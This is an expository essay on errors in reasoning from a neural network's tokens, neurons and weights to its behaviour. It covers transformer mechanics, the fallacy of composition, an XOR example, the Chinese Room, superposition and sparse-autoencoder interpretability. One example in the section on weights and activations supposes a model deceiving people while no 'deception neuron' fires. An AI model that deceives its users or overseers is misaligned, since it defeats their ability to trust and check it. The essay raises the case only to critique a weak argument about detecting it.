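# Errors in reasoning from tokens, neurons and weights to what a neural network does

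## What tokens, weights and neurons are

An artificial neural network is a system of arithmetic operations whose numerical settings come from training on examples. Many disputes about such networks depend on part-to-whole inferences, which draw a conclusion about the whole network or its behaviour from premises about its components. *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, a July 2024 discussion paper by the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, makes one such inference. It argues that a large language model stores no personal data because no information about a person is carried by the fragments from which the model assembles the name Mia Müller ("M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller"), or by the mathematical relationships the model learns between such fragments.

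Judging an argument that reasons from the fragments to the model requires knowing what the model does with the fragments. The regulator's own example, the German sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied"), is short enough to follow through the whole process.

### From text to embeddings

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible continuation. Large language models do this with a neural network of many layers, nearly always a transformer.

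A model takes in and produces language as tokens, which are fixed fragments of text; calling them words is a simplification. In English most tokens are whole words. Tokenizers split German into smaller pieces, and Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy. The tokenizer of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, cuts the Mia Müller sentence into eight: "M", "ia", " Mü", "ller", " hat", " gel", "ogen" and the full stop (a space counts as part of the token that follows it). Each token has a number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. In GPT-3's vocabulary, "M" is 44 and "ogen" is 6644. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which describes two models whose weights anyone can download, gives a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, and Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives one of about 262,000.

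The model first looks up each token in its embedding table, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The row is the token's embedding, the list of numbers by which the model first represents it. In gpt-oss-120b each row has 2,880 numbers, all set by training. The lookup does not depend on context, so "ogen" gets the same row in "gelogen" as in the German word "personenbezogen" ("relating to a person"). So at this stage the regulator has a point, since the row for "ogen" contains nothing about which sentence the token came from or whom that sentence was about.

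### Attention and feed-forward layers

After the lookup there is one list of numbers for each position in the text, eight lists for this sentence. Each layer of the transformer computes something from the lists and adds the result back in. Engineers call the running total at a position the residual stream. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a simplified formula for one layer, which in plainer notation comes to this:

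$$h_t^{\text{new}} = h_t + A(h_1, \dots, h_t) + F(h_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the list at position $t$ on entry to the layer, $A$ is the attention part of the layer, and $F$ is the feed-forward part. Real models also rescale the lists, and in most of them the feed-forward part works on the lists after attention has added to them. The attention term takes all the lists from $h_1$ to $h_t$ together, while the feed-forward term takes only $h_t$. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) likewise describes attention layers as moving information between token positions and feed-forward layers as processing each position separately.

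Each layer contains multiple attention heads that work in parallel (64 per layer in gpt-oss-120b). At every position, each head computes three shorter lists, called the query, key and value. The head compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, but not later ones, because the model has to predict those. The better a key matches the query, the more of the value at its position goes into the sum that the head adds to the stream.

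In the example, the list at "ller" can therefore include information from "M", "ia" and " Mü", and the list at "ogen" can include information from the whole sentence before it. The list at "ogen" starts as the same row of the embedding table as it would in "personenbezogen", but a few layers later the two lists can be completely different.

The feed-forward layers contain the neurons. A neuron multiplies every number in the incoming list $x$ by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function $f$. The result is one number, the neuron's activation $a$, and the neuron's contribution to the stream is that number times a second list of weights, $v$:

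$$a = f(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \text{contribution} = a\,v$$

A neuron whose activation is zero at some position adds nothing there. (Many recent models, gpt-oss included, use a gated variant in which each neuron computes two weighted sums and multiplies the results, but the general picture holds.)

Weights far outnumber neurons. The smallest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) has about 8 billion weights and roughly 459,000 neurons (32 layers of 14,336). A neuron doesn't have to correspond to one recognisable thing, because a network can represent more properties than it has neurons by letting their representations overlap, which researchers call superposition.

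### How the weights divide

Arguments about what models store often mention embeddings, which can be a small share of a model's weights. OpenAI gives a breakdown for gpt-oss-120b, which has 116.83 billion weights. The embedding table and a matching table at the output end have 1.16 billion of them (201,088 tokens times 2,880 numbers, twice), or about 1 per cent. The layers between the two tables hold the rest, with 0.96 billion weights in the attention layers and 114.71 billion in the feed-forward layers.

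The feed-forward share is so large partly because of a design called mixture of experts. Each feed-forward layer of gpt-oss-120b has 128 alternative blocks, and only four of them process any given token. Gemma 4 31B does not use this design. Google DeepMind lists 1.41 billion embedding weights for it and 29.29 billion weights in the later layers, so the embeddings make up about 5 per cent of the total.

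Embeddings can make up a much larger share of the weights in small models. Gemma 4 E2B, which Google DeepMind built to run on users' own devices, looks up additional embeddings for every layer, and its embedding tables contain more weights (2.74 billion) than everything between them (1.87 billion). But the Hamburg Commissioner identifies a model's learned "knowledge" with its embeddings, and if that means the token table, it leaves out nearly all the weights that training sets in a model like gpt-oss-120b. A count of weights can't show where the knowledge is, but it does give a reason to look beyond the embedding table.

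### From numbers back to text

Suppose the text so far is "Mia Müller hat gel". The model takes the final list at the last position, " gel", and computes from it a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax, a standard function, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The next token could be "ogen", which would make "gelogen" ("lied"), or "b", which would make "gelb" ("yellow"). One would expect a competent model to favour "ogen" heavily after "Mia Müller hat gel". If the words before " gel" were about the colour of a lemon, it should favour "b" instead, although the weights and the last token are the same.

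The program that runs the model then picks a token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. It appends the token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with "So long and thanks for", where the next word is "all" with probability 0.44 and "the" with probability 0.33. If the program picks "all", then "the" has probability 0.77 on the next run. The probability of getting "all the" is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

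The general form of that multiplication is the chain rule of probability. The probability of a text is the product of each token's probability given all the tokens before it:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

The Mia Müller sentence has eight factors: the probability of "M" at the start of a text, of "ia" after "M", of " Mü" after "M" and "ia", and so on to the full stop. The model supplies these factors. The rule itself follows from the definition of conditional probability and holds for any way of assigning probabilities to texts, whether or not it uses a neural network.

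In a transformer, each factor depends on all the preceding text, up to the maximum length the model can process, so the probability of "ogen" in the example can change if the name at the start of the sentence changes. It is easy to misread the factors as facts about pairs of neighbouring tokens, such as how often "ller" comes after " Mü", because some very simple language models do work like that.

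### Weights, activations and output

A claim that a model "contains" or "has" something may be about its weights, its activations or its output, and evidence about one of these can be poor evidence about another.

Developers store, copy and publish a model as its weights, which for gpt-oss-120b make up a file of 60.8 GiB. Strictly, the trained numbers in a network are its parameters, which include the added constants written $b$ above, but most people call them all weights. Only further training or deliberate editing changes them. Prompting the model leaves them unchanged and, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, alters only the context and the activations.

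Activations exist only while the network is processing an input, so the stored file contains none. The same weights produce one set of activations for "Mia Müller hat gelogen" and another for a weather report. An inspector who runs a hundred inputs and finds that some neuron stays at zero has learnt only how that neuron behaves on those inputs. Its activation on the next input depends on both the weights and that input, and the inspector may not know what that input will be.

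The output is the final text. It depends on the weights, the prompt and random sampling, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. Commercial chatbots usually also have filters, which can hold back text that the network has already produced. A sentence that never appears in testing may still have a fair probability under some prompt that nobody tried.

Common arguments have premises about different items on this list. "The weights are only numbers, so the model contains no copy of the book" has a premise about weights. "No neuron for deception is active, so the model is not deceiving anyone" has one about activations. The remark that "M" and "ller" are mere fragments is about the vocabulary, which developers normally fix before they train the network. A randomly initialised model has the same "M" and "ller" as the trained one, and anything the model learns about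 Mia Müller during training is in its weights.

### Experiments on the parts

Researchers have ways of testing what a component contributes, and the disputes lean on their results.

Ablation means switching off or replacing a component to see how behaviour changes. An experimenter might hold one neuron's activation at zero, or at its average over many texts, and compare the model's answers before and after.

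A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the input, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, from the network's activations. If it succeeds, the activations carry that information, but the network may not use it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) cautions that probing yields only correlations.

A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. It might run from an attention head in one layer to particular neurons in a later one. Researchers usually need interventions such as ablation to show that a proposed circuit carries out the computation, because knowing how the components are connected isn't enough to determine what they do on a real input.

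A model has memorised particular training data when its weights encode that data strongly enough for the model to reproduce it. Extraction is getting a model to output memorised training data. A match between output and training text is evidence of memorisation, but it can arise by chance, as the Hamburg Commissioner observes. Chance is an unlikely explanation when the passage is long or contains something like a telephone number. A failed extraction is weaker evidence against memorisation than a successful one is for it, because a different prompt might have worked.

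## When a property of the parts is a property of the whole

The Hamburg Commissioner argues from "no token carries information about a person" to "the model stores none". Logic textbooks discuss steps like this under the fallacy of composition, the mistake of giving a whole some property because its parts have it, when the property doesn't transfer. The fallacy of division is the same mistake made from whole to parts. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst, in *The fallacies of composition and division* (1999), give the example of an irresolute cabinet. Its ministers may all be very resolute but want different things, so the cabinet's irresolution doesn't show that they are irresolute.

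An argument from the parts to the whole can be good. If every part of a desk is metal, the desk is metal. In *The Fallacy of Composition*, Gough and Daniel (2009) quote the philosopher William Rowe's 1962 conclusion that there can be "no formal or general characterisation" of the fallacy. We have to know what F is to judge the argument "all the parts are F, so the whole is F".

Gough and Daniel suggest writing down the premise that the arguer left out. The most general version, "what is true of the parts is true of the whole", is false, since a team with the best player in every position may not be the best team. A premise about one particular property is more likely to be true. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst use a similar standard, on which an argument should be valid either as it stands or once somebody spells out its unexpressed premises. Whether the argument is a fallacy then depends on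 whether the premise that would make it valid is true.

Finocchiaro (2013), in *Debts, Oligarchies, and Holisms*, doubts that the fallacy of composition is a distinctive kind of error and argues that the label covers several kinds of argument. That may well be right, but anyone can look for the missing premise and check it without settling what to call the mistake.

### Which properties carry over

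*Composition*, an entry on the reference site Fallacy Files, uses two terms from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A property is "expansive" if a whole has it whenever all its parts do, and "dissective" if every part has it whenever the whole does. Visibility is expansive. A human body is visible to the naked eye even though its individual cells aren't, so invisibility is not expansive. It is dissective, because all the parts of an invisible thing are invisible, and so one visible part is enough to make a thing visible.

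These terms are useful, but they only label whether a property carries over. One cannot tell whether "stores information about Mia Müller" is expansive without already knowing the answer to the dispute.

Van Eemeren and Grootendorst offer something closer to a test. They first ask whether the property is absolute or relative. "Green" is absolute, because one can tell whether a pea is green without comparing it with anything. "Small" is relative, because a small pea is small only in comparison with other peas. They then ask whether the property depends on structure, meaning the way the parts fit together. Only a property that is both absolute and independent of structure passes from parts to whole, or from whole to parts.

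A tin of green peas is a green lot of peas, but a tin of small peas may hold a very large quantity of them, because "small" is relative. "Poisonous" is absolute but depends on structure, so sodium and chlorine can both be poisonous (their example) while the compound of the two is table salt. Shape also depends on structure, since four triangles can be arranged into a larger triangle or a rectangle. "World-class" is both relative and dependent on structure. A team of world-class football players may not be a world-class team, because teams are judged by a different standard from players and the players also have to suit one another.

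Language has many structure-dependent properties. "Mia Müller hat gelogen" is a statement, but the same four words in the order "Hat Mia Müller gelogen" form a question. Goodman's theory of parts and wholes can't account for this difference, because it holds that the same basic parts never make up more than one whole, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains. The theory suits a heap of sand but not neural networks, since two networks can have exactly the same weights in different places and behave very differently.

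Gough and Daniel's stricter version of the test accepts the transfer of an absolute property only where the whole is homogeneous, like punch in a bowl. That seems too strict, because it would rule out the metal desk, whose drawers, legs and screws aren't homogeneous. The test only needs to exclude properties that depend on structure, and being metal is not one of them.

The original test can fail for quantities. Suppose each pea in a tin weighs less than a gram. A gram is the same standard for a pea and for a tinful, and arrangement doesn't affect weight, yet the tinful weighs far more than a gram. To reason about amounts from parts to whole, one has to know how the amounts combine.

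Plural statements can also mislead. Gough and Daniel distinguish distributive statements, which are about each member of a group, from collective ones, which are about the group together. In their example, the brothers of a Canadian hockey family are "numerous and talented". "Talented" describes each brother, while "numerous" describes only the group. Similarly, "The weights carry no information about Canberra" could mean that no single weight carries any or that all the weights together carry none. The first claim may be true and the second false, but because the same sentence can express both, an arguer can move from one to the other without noticing the inference.

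### Aggregative properties

The philosopher William Wimsatt, in *Aggregativity* (1997), set out four conditions that a property must meet for the whole to be, in that respect, nothing more than the sum of its parts. In plain terms they are these:

- **Substitution.** The property stays the same if one rearranges the parts or swaps some of them for others of the same kind.
- **Size.** Adding or removing parts changes how much of the property there is, but not what kind of property it is.
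- **Regrouping.** The property stays the same if one takes the whole apart into sub-assemblies and puts them back together.
- **Interaction.** The parts do not help or hinder one another in any way that affects the property.

A property that meets all four conditions is aggregative. The mass of a heap of gravel is aggregative to any precision a builder needs, but volume often isn't. For example, 50 ml of alcohol and 50 ml of water make about 96 ml when mixed, because the molecules pack together differently. Gough and Daniel discuss an economic example of interaction, the paradox of thrift. One household that saves more gets richer, but if all households save more at once, they cut one another's incomes, and national wealth may fall.

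The size of a model's file passes. In the file for gpt-oss-120b, each weight takes up about 4.5 bits on average. Exchange any two weights stored in the same format and the file is exactly as long as before. Delete a layer and the file shrinks by the size of that layer. Publishers of large models usually split them into several smaller files, and the sizes of those add up to the same total, give or take a short header in each. No weight takes up more room because of the value next to it. (This last point stops being true if somebody compresses the file, since compression programs save space by exploiting patterns across many numbers. So even file size is aggregative only under a given way of storing the weights.)

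Suppose a model reliably answers "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia, however the question is worded. We can call this knowing the fact, leaving aside whether knowledge requires more.

Randomly shuffling the weights within each layer leaves the file the same length, but the model will almost certainly produce gibberish. Some shuffles don't change what the model does, such as exchanging two neurons in a layer together with all their incoming and outgoing weights, but the substitution condition covers arbitrary rearrangements. If weights are deleted, the probability of "Canberra" might fall slightly, collapse or even rise, and the number of deleted weights doesn't determine which. Regrouping fails because each layer works on what earlier layers have produced, so running the layers in a different order is a different computation. Components also interact directly, since a neuron's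 activation depends on what other components have added to the list of numbers it reads.

Wimsatt calls a property emergent when it isn't aggregative, and holds that emergent properties can still be reduced, meaning explained by the parts and their organisation. A model's knowledge can therefore be emergent in this sense without being mysterious. A fact also needn't be spread over all the weights. A car's ability to steer isn't aggregative either, but it depends on some parts of the car much more than on others.

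In *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems* (2006), Wimsatt warns that it is easy to see more aggregativity than there is, for instance by relying on an approximation or by carrying a result over from one way of dividing a system to another. This mistake is easy to make with neural networks because so much of their computation is addition. Neurons add their contributions to a running total, which can lead people to assume that the network's abilities must also be sums.

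### A network that computes XOR

A network with two hidden units, the units between input and output, is enough to show why it needn't be. XOR, or "exclusive or", is the function that gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on and 0 otherwise. Let unit 1 fire if at least one input is on, and unit 2 fire if both are. The output is unit 1 minus unit 2:

$$h_1 = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x_1+x_2 \ge 1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad h_2 = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x_1+x_2 \ge 2\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad y = h_1 - h_2$$

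| Inputs | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The network matches XOR on all four rows. Unit 1 alone matches it on three, and unit 2 alone matches it on one, fewer than the two expected from random guessing.

One might suspect that somebody simply chose the units badly, and that a cleverer unit could do the job by itself. No unit of this type can. Such a unit fires when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b > 0$, for some weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and a constant $b$. To compute XOR it would have to satisfy all of the following:

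$$b \le 0, \qquad w_1 + b > 0, \qquad w_2 + b > 0, \qquad w_1 + w_2 + b \le 0$$

Adding the two middle conditions gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2b > 0$, so $w_1 + w_2 + b > -b$. Since $b$ is at most zero, $-b$ is at least zero, so $w_1 + w_2 + b$ is positive, which contradicts the last condition. No part of this kind can therefore compute XOR, although two of them and a subtraction can.

The output, unit 1 minus unit 2, is a sum of two contributions, one with a minus sign. For a given input, the output number is therefore aggregative in the contributions, but the function the network computes is not. Swapping the two output weights keeps the same parts and the same set of numbers, but the output becomes unit 2 minus unit 1, which is −1 where XOR is 1. Removing unit 2 leaves a network that computes "or" exactly, which is a different function from XOR and not a smaller amount of it.

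### Four argument forms

Most arguments from the parts of a network to the whole have one of four forms. Each becomes valid with a suitable extra premise.

| Argument | Form | Premise that would make it valid |
|---|---|---|
| From absence | No part has F, so the whole lacks F. | If the whole had F, at least one part would have F. |
| From presence | A part has F, so the whole has F. | Whenever a part has F, the whole has F. |
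| From removal | Removing a part changes (or does not change) behaviour F, so F is (or is not) located in that part. | Removing a part changes F if F is located there, and only then. |
| From error rates | Each part fails at rate e, so the whole fails at a rate computed from e alone. | A known rule, covering how the parts are arranged and how their failures go together, gives the whole's failure rate for every e. |

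The argument from absence needs the premise that if no part has F, the whole doesn't have F either. This is true when F is "contains lead", so inspectors can conclude that a toy contains no lead if none of its parts do. The premise is false for "computes XOR", as the proof about single units shows.

The argument from presence also works for "contains lead", since one part containing lead is enough. But it can mislead in the little network. Unit 2 fires exactly when both inputs are on, so it distinguishes "both on" from "both off", but the network's output is 0 in both cases. Someone who found unit 2 and concluded that the network's output indicates when both inputs are on would be wrong, even though that information is present inside the network.

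Removal takes more care, partly because people rarely say what "located" means. The method of ablation can also change which unit seems more important. With unit 2 set to zero, the network gets three of the four rows right, and with unit 1 set to zero it gets only one right, which seems to show that XOR is located mainly in unit 1. If the experimenter instead holds each unit in turn at its average over the four rows, and rounds the output to the nearer of 0 and 1, the network gets three rows right in both cases. The table shows that unit 1 computes "or" and unit 2 computes "and", and XOR is located in neither.

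A removal that has no effect can also mislead. If the network has a duplicate of unit 2, and the output subtracts 1 when one or both copies fire, removing either copy alone changes nothing. Removing both makes the network compute OR instead of XOR, so it would be a mistake to infer from the single removals that neither copy contributes to XOR.

As for error rates, take two components that each fail 10 per cent of the time. If the whole needs both of them and they fail independently, it fails 19 per cent of the time. If either is enough, it fails 1 per cent of the time. If the two always fail together, the answer is 10 per cent in both designs. The same e gives three different results. Where the whole needs all of n parts, and the parts fail independently, the rate is

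$$1 - (1-e)^n$$

and this climbs quickly: a hundred parts with a 1 per cent failure rate give about 63 per cent. The formula is correct under its assumptions. People do apply it where one component can catch another's mistake, for instance to models that write one token at a time, and there it needs a separate defence. Unit 1 is wrong about XOR on a quarter of the inputs, and on precisely those inputs unit 2 cancels the error.

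### Leibniz's mill and the Chinese Room

The argument from absence is older than neural networks. In the *Monadology* (1714), Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz imagines a machine whose structure makes it think, feel and perceive. He supposes it enlarged until a person could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find only parts pushing one another, and nothing that explains a perception. Leibniz concludes that perception must belong to simple substances, which have no parts, and not to machines.

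If the argument is only that the machine doesn't perceive because none of its parts does, it is no better than the same argument about XOR. Leibniz also designed a calculating machine that could multiply. A visitor walking through an enlarged version would see drums and gears, none of which can multiply two numbers, but would be wrong to conclude that the machine can't.

But Leibniz's point was about explanation, and there the comparison with arithmetic fails. Someone who studied how the drums and gears engage could work out that the machine multiplies, but it is far less clear that studying the workings of a machine or a brain would reveal that it perceives. Leibniz thought it wouldn't, because a perception unites many things in one, while a machine is only an aggregate without real unity. With that premise added, the argument is valid. The dispute is then about whether perception requires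 such unity and whether machines lack it, and imagining a walk through the mill does little to settle either.

John Searle's Chinese Room, from *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), replaces Leibniz's machinery with a person. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the rules, which refer to the symbols only by their shapes, and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough by itself for understanding, since the man does everything a computer does when it runs one.

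According to the systems reply, which Searle discusses in the same paper, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the paper and the stored symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. The man's failure to understand Chinese is no more evidence against this than unit 2's poor score is evidence that the network can't compute XOR.

Searle answers that the man could memorise the rule book, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the whole system. Searle says the man would still understand no Chinese, so the system wouldn't either.

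This reverses the inference, because the man was part of the system in the room, but the system is part of the man once he has memorised it. Searle now argues that because the man doesn't understand Chinese, nothing within him does. That requires the premise that a person understands whatever any part of him understands. Many properties don't carry over from part to whole in this way. For example, when a laptop runs a program that imitates an old games console, the imitated console can crash while the laptop keeps working. It is an open question whether understanding is also like this, but Searle assumes in the memorising story that it isn't.

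Searle also argues, without relying on the man, that programs deal only in the form of symbols and that form is never enough for meaning. If that is true, neither the man nor the whole system understands, and there is no part-to-whole inference to criticise. The systems reply doesn't refute this argument. It also gives no reason to think that the system understands, as Searle complained.

### The mereological fallacy and false premises

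In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker accuse many neuroscientists of a "mereological fallacy" (mereology is the theory of parts and wholes) for saying that the brain believes, decides or interprets things. They argue that only the whole human being does these things, and that saying the brain does them is senseless rather than false. Daniel Dennett replied that ascribing a reduced kind of belief or decision to parts can be useful, provided each part does less than the whole it helps to explain.

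Someone who says "This neuron knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia" ascribes knowledge to a part of a neural network. If this is a mistake, it lies in the ascription itself, whereas the fallacy of composition requires an inference from the parts to the whole. A person who never says that neurons know things can still commit that fallacy by arguing that, since no neuron knows anything, the network doesn't either.

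In fact anyone who accepts Bennett and Hacker's view has a strong reason to reject that argument. If only a whole can believe or know something, then "no part knows it" is true of every system, including a well-informed human being, and is no evidence at all about what the whole knows. (Bennett and Hacker would not conclude that a network does know things. They tie such words to the behaviour of living creatures.)

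Some arguments from parts fail for the simpler reason that their premise about the parts is false. Suppose someone says of the XOR network that neither hidden unit responds differently to one input than to both, so the output can't be different in the two cases. The inference is valid because the output depends only on the two hidden units. But unit 2 does change, from 0 to 1, and measuring the activations is enough to refute the argument. More measurements of the single units wouldn't help refute "neither unit computes XOR, so the network doesn't", because that premise is true.

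## How a network holds information that no single neuron holds

The two hidden units of the XOR network are easy to describe, because one computes "or" and the other computes "and". Neurons in trained networks are often harder to describe. Suppose an inspector searches a language model for a neuron that responds to Canberra, finds none, and concludes that the model doesn't represent Canberra. This is an argument from absence, with the unstated premise that anything a network represents is represented by some neuron on its own. Whether that premise is true depends on how the network encodes information.

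### Local and distributed representations

In *Distributed Representations* (1986), Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart call a representation local when it uses one unit for each thing represented. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity over many units represents each thing, and each unit helps represent many things.

The second half of that definition matters more here. If ten neurons respond to Canberra and to nothing else, many units represent one thing, but each of the ten is still a Canberra neuron. The philosopher Tim van Gelder called such a code merely "extended". According to LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*, van Gelder argued in 1991 that a distributed representation in the strong sense must use the same resources for different items, and that this is a matter of degree. He called this sharing "superposition", which was already the central idea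 of his 1989 dissertation, *Distributed Representation*.

A network can also lack a neuron for something even though each of its neurons is easy to understand. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) discusses codes for coloured shapes. With four colours and four shapes, a local code needs 16 neurons, one for each combination. A code with four neurons for colours and four for shapes needs only eight, which Olah calls composition. A green square then activates the "green" and "square" neurons, and no neuron stands for the combination. Four neurons are enough if each of the 16 combinations gets its own pattern of on and off, but in general no neuron in that code stands for green or for square. That code also can't represent two objects at once, because all 16 patterns are already in use.

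### Three features in two neurons

Interpretability researchers now use "superposition" in a narrower sense than van Gelder's. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses the word for a layer that represents more features than it has dimensions, which for a layer of neurons means more features than neurons. A feature is a property of the input, such as being in French or mentioning a dog. The activations of two neurons are the coordinates of a point on a plane, and a feature's direction is the direction in which that point moves as the feature gets stronger.

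Three features in two neurons is enough to see how this works. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, analyse an arrangement with the three directions at 120 degrees to one another:

$$d_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

If the features have strengths $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$, none of them negative, the two activations together are $h = f_1d_1 + f_2d_2 + f_3d_3$. (These toy neurons only add, so their activations can be negative.) To read feature $i$ back, take the dot product of $h$ with $d_i$, and replace a negative result by zero:

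$$\hat f_i = \max(0,\ d_i \cdot h)$$

The replacement of negatives by zero is a standard operation called ReLU. With every active feature at strength 1, the results are as follows.

| Active features | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Dot products with $d_1$, $d_2$, $d_3$ | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
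| 3 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the readout recovers it exactly at any strength. But neuron 1 responds to all three features, and an activation of −0.5 there could come from feature 2 or feature 3. A zero on neuron 2 could mean that feature 1 is active or that no feature is. Together, the two neurons carry information that neither carries alone, so the inspector's missing premise is false for this network.

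When features 1 and 2 are both active, the readout gives 0.5 for each instead of 1. This error, called interference, comes from the overlap between the directions. Part of it can be corrected with a better readout. If at least one of the three features is always off, subtracting the smallest dot product from all three and multiplying the results by two thirds always gives the right strengths (for the fifth row, 1, 1 and 0). The activations therefore still held the information that the simple readout missed. When all three features are equally active, the information is lost, because the activations are the same as when no features are active, and no readout can distinguish the two cases.

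A neuron that responds to several features isn't proof of superposition. Shi and colleagues give the example of two neurons and two features. The features' directions are at right angles to each other but diagonal to the neurons' axes, so both neurons respond to both features. Yet there are only as many features as neurons, and the features don't interfere.

### Why it pays when features are sparse

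A feature is sparse if it is usually zero, as "mentions a dog" is for most text. Let each of the three features be on (strength 1) with probability $p$, independently of the others. From the table, the expected squared error of the simple readout is $1.5p^2(1+p)$. Without superposition, we could give features 1 and 2 a neuron each and always guess the average for feature 3, for an expected squared error of $p(1-p)$. Superposition has the lower error whenever $p$ is below one third. If each feature is on 1 per cent of the time, the error with superposition is about 65 times smaller.

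Training produces such arrangements without anyone designing them. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features of differing importance in two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were rarely zero, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and did not store the other three. When each feature was zero 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, in directions that formed a pentagon. A network without the ReLU stored only as many features as it had dimensions, however often the features were zero. The ReLU matters because it sets negative interference, such as the −0.5s in the table, to zero, so that interference adds no error to the reconstruction.

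These are toy networks, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what would generalise to real ones. Later theory also found limits in the toy networks themselves. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes a partial regime, in which the directions overlap but the network still leaves out some features. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), more frequent features tend to be better represented, and most features are represented either at nearly full length or hardly at all. A toy network can therefore lack a feature, most likely a rare one.

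### How many directions fit

A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another. If small overlaps are tolerable there is room for far more, and a coin-tossing argument shows why. Make each direction by tossing a coin for each of its $d$ coordinates and writing $+1/\sqrt d$ or $-1/\sqrt d$. The overlap (dot product) of two such directions is the average of $d$ random signs, which is usually close to zero when $d$ is large. By a standard inequality, the chance that its size exceeds $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$. Since $N$ directions form fewer than $N^2/2$ pairs, the chance that any pair overlaps by more than $\varepsilon$ is less than $N^2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$. This is no more than 1 as long as

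$$N \le e^{d\varepsilon^2/4}$$

and so a set of that many nearly orthogonal directions must exist. For the 2,880 dimensions of gpt-oss-120b and overlaps of up to 0.2, the formula gives $e^{28.8}$, or about three trillion directions.

The model can use fewer features than that, because interference adds up. Five other active features, each overlapping by 0.2, could together produce a false reading as strong as a real one. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, worked out how many neurons a layer needs if at most $k$ out of $m$ features are active at once and a dot product has to recover every feature to a fixed accuracy. A number proportional to $k^2 \log m$ is enough, and they prove that it can't be much lower. Squaring the total number of features only doubles the number of neurons needed, while doubling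 the number of features active at once quadruples it. Non-linear readouts need only about $k\log(m/k)$ neurons. So the number of storable features can be exponential in the number of neurons, provided that few features are active at once.

### Searching for the directions

In a toy network the researcher chooses the features, but in a trained language model nobody knows the directions in advance. The most popular method of searching for them is the sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that learns to reproduce the activations $h$ of some layer from a long list of numbers $z$, most of them zero:

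$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b), \qquad \hat h = W_d z + c$$

Training adjusts $W_e$, $W_d$, $b$ and $c$ to make the following as small as possible over many texts:

$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term penalises bad reconstruction, the second penalises using many entries of $z$ at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Newer versions enforce sparsity in other ways. Each column of $W_d$ is a candidate feature direction. In the two-neuron example, if mostly one feature is active at a time, the points would be scattered along three lines. With three entries, the total penalty would be lowest when each line has its own entry. Researchers label an entry by reading the texts on which it is largest.

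In 2023 Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. They obtained more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. Someone checking neurons one by one would have missed most of them. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model, using autoencoders with up to 34 million entries. Their report, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, became known for a feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, both in text in several languages and in pictures. When they held this feature at ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. They also compared a sample of features with the neurons in earlier layers, and 82 per cent of the features had no correlation above 0.3 with any of those neurons.

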